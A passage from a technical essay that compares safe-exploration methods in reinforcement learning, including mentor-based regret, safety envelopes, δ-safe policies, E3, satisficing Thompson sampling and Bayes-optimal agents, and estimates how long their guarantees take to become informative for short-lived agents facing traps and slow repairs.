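Regret in this theorem compares the agent with its mentor, who may be far from optimal. An agent that asks the mentor at every step therefore has zero regret, however short its lifetime. But a short lifetime rules out a proof that the agent can manage with much less help. If the mentor has the time, an operator with a one-year deployment may do better to pay for constant supervision than to rely on the theorem.

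### Starting from actions known to be safe

An agent without a mentor can start with actions it already knows are harmless and use them to learn which others are. Kosoy calls a version of this idea an expanding safety envelope. Each hypothesis comes with a list of safe actions, including an optimal one for every state. The agent picks at random among the actions that are safe under all its remaining hypotheses, observes their effects and rules out some hypotheses. It then repeats the process with a longer list of actions that are safe under all the hypotheses that are left.

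Suppose the two-button machine has a third, harmless button. It gives no reward, but it flashes a lamp with probability 0.9 if the left button is the harmful one and 0.1 if the right one is. The operator presses it until the numbers of flashes and non-flashes differ by three. This takes fewer than four presses on average and leaves a one-in-730 chance of misidentifying the harmful button. With a 1,000-step repair, the expected loss falls from 500 steps to about five. The loss still depends on D, but D is now multiplied by that small chance of error.

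Without the lamp, the agent has no safe first action and the method fails. Kosoy notes that it is computationally feasible to check in advance whether the method will succeed for a given list of hypotheses. With both traps and quasi-traps, the agent would be optimistic about uncertainties it can resolve with little loss and pessimistic about those that would take large losses to resolve. That seems right for a short lifetime, even without a regret bound to support it.

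*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives a guarantee about returning to the starting state, but none about reward. A policy is δ-safe if an agent recalled at a random moment could get back to its starting state with probability at least δ. The same return plan has to work across all the environments the agent considers possible, because knowing that a route back exists is no use unless the agent knows which route it is.

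Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so Moldovan and Abbeel impose a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently but that rules out some safe policies. They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring two square kilometres of Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could descend steep slopes but not climb them. Without a safety condition, it soon got stuck in a crater. With δ = 0.98 it learned more than twice as much about the terrain, and with δ = 0.7 about 11 times as much. Planning each step took about six seconds at δ = 0.98, compared with 1.6 without the condition.

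This guarantee holds from the first step if the agent's beliefs about the terrain are accurate, but it only requires that the agent can return eventually. In a communicating MDP, every policy meets that requirement, including one that breaks a machine with a ten-year repair. Moldovan and Abbeel mention a variant that requires a return within H steps, which is what a short-lived agent needs. If H is one year, the chance of returning from the ten-year repair is about 10%, so a policy that breaks the machine would fail any test that requires a high probability of return. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) finds states with a path back to the safe set by working outwards one step at a time, so it could impose a similar deadline by stopping after H rounds.

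### How safe exploration expands, and where it stops

Later methods replace beliefs about the whole environment with a starting set of safe states and an assumption that similar states are similarly safe. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) assumes that safety changes by at most L per unit of distance. The agent can therefore get a lower bound on a state's safety by taking its lowest estimate for a nearby state and subtracting L times the distance between them. Suppose a robot needs a safety score of 0.5, L is 0.1 per metre, and it is confident that one spot scores at least 0.8. It can then count every spot within three metres as safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the chance of failure, the robot never enters an unsafe state.

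Such an agent may never reach the best rewards. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) proves that its algorithm completely explores the part of the environment it can reach safely, but that part may be small. In *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026), exploration ends when the agent can't expand the safe zone without learning more and can't learn more without leaving the zone.

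*Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter, 2020) adds a guarantee about reward. The agent learns about dangerous actions from harmless ones that work in the same way, as a tightrope walker might practise on a rope close to the ground. It is given the set of immediately dangerous actions and a minimum size for any non-zero transition probability, without which it could never rule out a rare accident.

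They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never takes a dangerous action and falls noticeably short of the best safe policy on only a limited number of steps. The bound on the number of such steps uses a communication time instead of the diameter D. The communication time is the time within which the agent can get from any state in a safe region to any other with probability at least one half, without leaving the region.

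The safety guarantee is useful immediately, but the reward guarantee isn't. Suppose the ten-button machine has a communication time of 100 steps, γ is 0.99, and the agent falls short whenever it loses more than 1% of the maximum discounted reward. Ignoring constants and allowing a 5% chance of failure, the limit on the number of steps where the agent falls short is about 10¹⁹, or 500 billion years. Roderick and colleagues say they weren't trying to prove a tight bound, so this limit is a poor estimate of how quickly the agent learns.

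A designer can also use their method against quasi-traps. If the broken machine's state gives zero reward, it counts as safe as long as the agent is certain to get out eventually, and a ten-year repair lengthens the communication time. If the designer gives that state a negative reward, the agent must avoid any action that could lead there. The repair time should then no longer matter, because the agent never has to wait for a repair.

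### Competing with policies that pay off soon

An agent can also have an easier benchmark. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, observe that some policies earn high rewards only after a long delay, so no agent can match them any sooner. They define a policy's mixing time as the number of steps after which its average reward stays within ε of its long-run value, whatever the starting state. Their algorithm, E3, competes with the best policy whose mixing time is at most M:

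1. In an unfamiliar state, the agent takes the action it has tried least often there.
2. After enough visits, the state becomes "known" and joins a partial model of the environment. The model treats everything outside the known states as a single dead end.
3. In a known state, the agent plans M steps ahead. If it can earn close to the best M-step reward without leaving the known states, it does so. If it can't, the best policy must often lead outside, so the agent can find a plan that has a reasonable chance of reaching an unfamiliar state.

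Every plan therefore either earns a good reward or has a fair chance of giving the agent new information. Kearns and Singh's bound on the number of steps is polynomial, but it works out to about S⁵M⁵/ε⁶, treating the number of actions as a constant and ignoring logarithms. With S = 10 and M = 100, the guarantee becomes informative after 10¹⁵ steps, or 32 million years at one step per second. Kearns and Singh call their bounds far too large for practical use and say they made no serious attempt to reduce them.

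Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, prove a much smaller bound. They define a policy's averaging time τ as the smallest number such that, over any T steps and after any history, its average reward is within τ/T of its long-run value. Compared with all policies of averaging time at most τ, their agent has a regret of order

(√(SA) + τ) · T^(4/5) + SA · T^(1/5) + τ⁵ + ΔT.

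S now counts the agent's summaries of its history instead of the environment's states, which may be infinite in number. Δ measures how much useful information the summaries lose, and a longer lifetime does not remove that loss. In one simulation, the agent runs a service station that gets fewer customers if any of the last dozen had to wait too long. The agent's summary records only whether a customer is present, but the agent still learns that paying for faster service brings in more business.

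With 100 summary-action pairs and Δ = 0, and ignoring constants, the bound becomes informative after about 46 hours for τ = 1, 43 days for τ = 10 and 1,600 years for τ = 100.

This helps when the best policy requires a long setup. Suppose a machine has a standard mode that gives a reward of 0.9 per step and is available immediately from any state. A precision mode gives 1 per step, but only after a calibration that takes a million steps and gives no reward. The diameter is about a million steps, but the policy of always using standard mode has an averaging time of at most 1. In a one-month run at one step per second, calibration would take nearly 12 days, so standard mode is the better choice and the bound for τ = 1 is the relevant one.

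Using the averaging time does not help when repairs are slow, because both definitions include starts from the worst state. On the two-button machine with a 1,000-step repair, always pressing the harmless button has an averaging time of about 1,000, since the policy might start with a broken machine. Always pressing the harmful button has an averaging time of about 1. An operator who presses the harmful button with a fixed probability and has an averaging time of ten steps or less earns at most about 1% of the maximum reward. A short averaging time therefore gives an informative bound, but the bound compares the agent with a very poor benchmark.

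Permanent traps cause the same problem. For environments that contain them, Kearns and Singh compare what the agent earns with what a policy earns from its worst starting state. If a broken machine can't be repaired, a policy that starts with the machine broken earns zero, so an agent that immediately breaks the machine still meets the target.

### Settling for a good-enough action

In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) keep the whole range of actions but have the agent look for a nearly optimal action, because finding an optimal one can require far more information. Their algorithm, satisficing Thompson sampling, chooses each action with the probability that it is the agent's target, which can be any action within ε of the best.

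Suppose a player has 1,000 pulls and a million slot machines to choose from. Each machine pays the same amount on every pull, and these amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A player who keeps searching for the best machine tries a new one on every pull and earns about 500 less than the best machine would have paid over the 1,000 pulls. If the player instead settles on the first machine that pays at least 0.95, the search takes 20 tries on average and the shortfall is about 35.

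In information-theoretic terms, finding the best of a million machines takes about 13.8 nats, while finding one in the top 5% takes about 3. For ordinary Thompson sampling, *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) quotes a regret bound of √(AHT/2), where H is the information needed to identify the best action. With a million machines, this bound is vacuous until the player has made about seven million pulls. Russo and Van Roy's bound replaces H with the least information needed to achieve a chosen level of loss. For bandits with infinitely many arms, they find that the advantage over ordinary Thompson sampling can be arbitrarily large. In *Deciding What to Learn* (2021), the agent chooses its own target and revises it as it learns.

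These results are for bandits, in which a bad choice loses only one pull. On a machine that can break, a modest target reduces the number of experiments but not the loss from each one. If 20 of the 100 state-action pairs are enough to find a good one, the agent skips four-fifths of the search, but it may still spend D steps recovering from each failure. The agent can avoid all experiments, and the failures they cause, only if the operator already has a routine that is good enough.

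### Acting on a prior

A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible environment, and follows the plan with the highest expected reward over its actual lifetime. The guarantees above limit a loss, whereas this agent's guarantee is that no learning algorithm can have a higher expected reward under that prior. The Bayes-optimal guarantee holds for a lifetime of any length, so it has no threshold time.

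Bayes-optimal behaviour can still have high regret. Suppose the agent in the two-door problem can also stay in the corridor, for a reward of 0.6 per step. If Hell is permanent, choosing a random door yields an average of only 0.5 per step, so the Bayes-optimal agent stays in the corridor. Its regret is 0.4T for any lifetime T, because an agent that knew which door led to Heaven would get 1 per step.

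Slow recovery needs no special treatment in this calculation. If the average escape time from Hell equals the lifetime, a random door is worth 0.68 per step, and the agent should take the risk. If escape takes ten lifetimes on average, a random door is worth 0.52 per step, and the agent should stay in the corridor. D affects the decision only through the reward the agent would lose within its lifetime, so the agent doesn't have to decide whether Hell is a trap or a quasi-trap.

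The Bayes-optimal plan is hard to compute, since ten steps on the ten-button machine allow up to 10²⁰ combinations of actions and outcomes. When there are no traps, posterior sampling gets close to Bayes-optimal performance over a long run with a manageable amount of computation, at least for a short list of small environments. But it acts as if each environment it samples were the true one, which sooner or later leads it into a trap if there are any. When there are traps, finding the Bayes-optimal plan is NP-hard even if every action has a predictable outcome, and so is closely approximating its value.

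The plan also depends on the quality of the prior. An operator who is 99% sure that the left button is harmless will press it straight away. If they are wrong and the machine can't be repaired, they lose the entire lifetime's reward.
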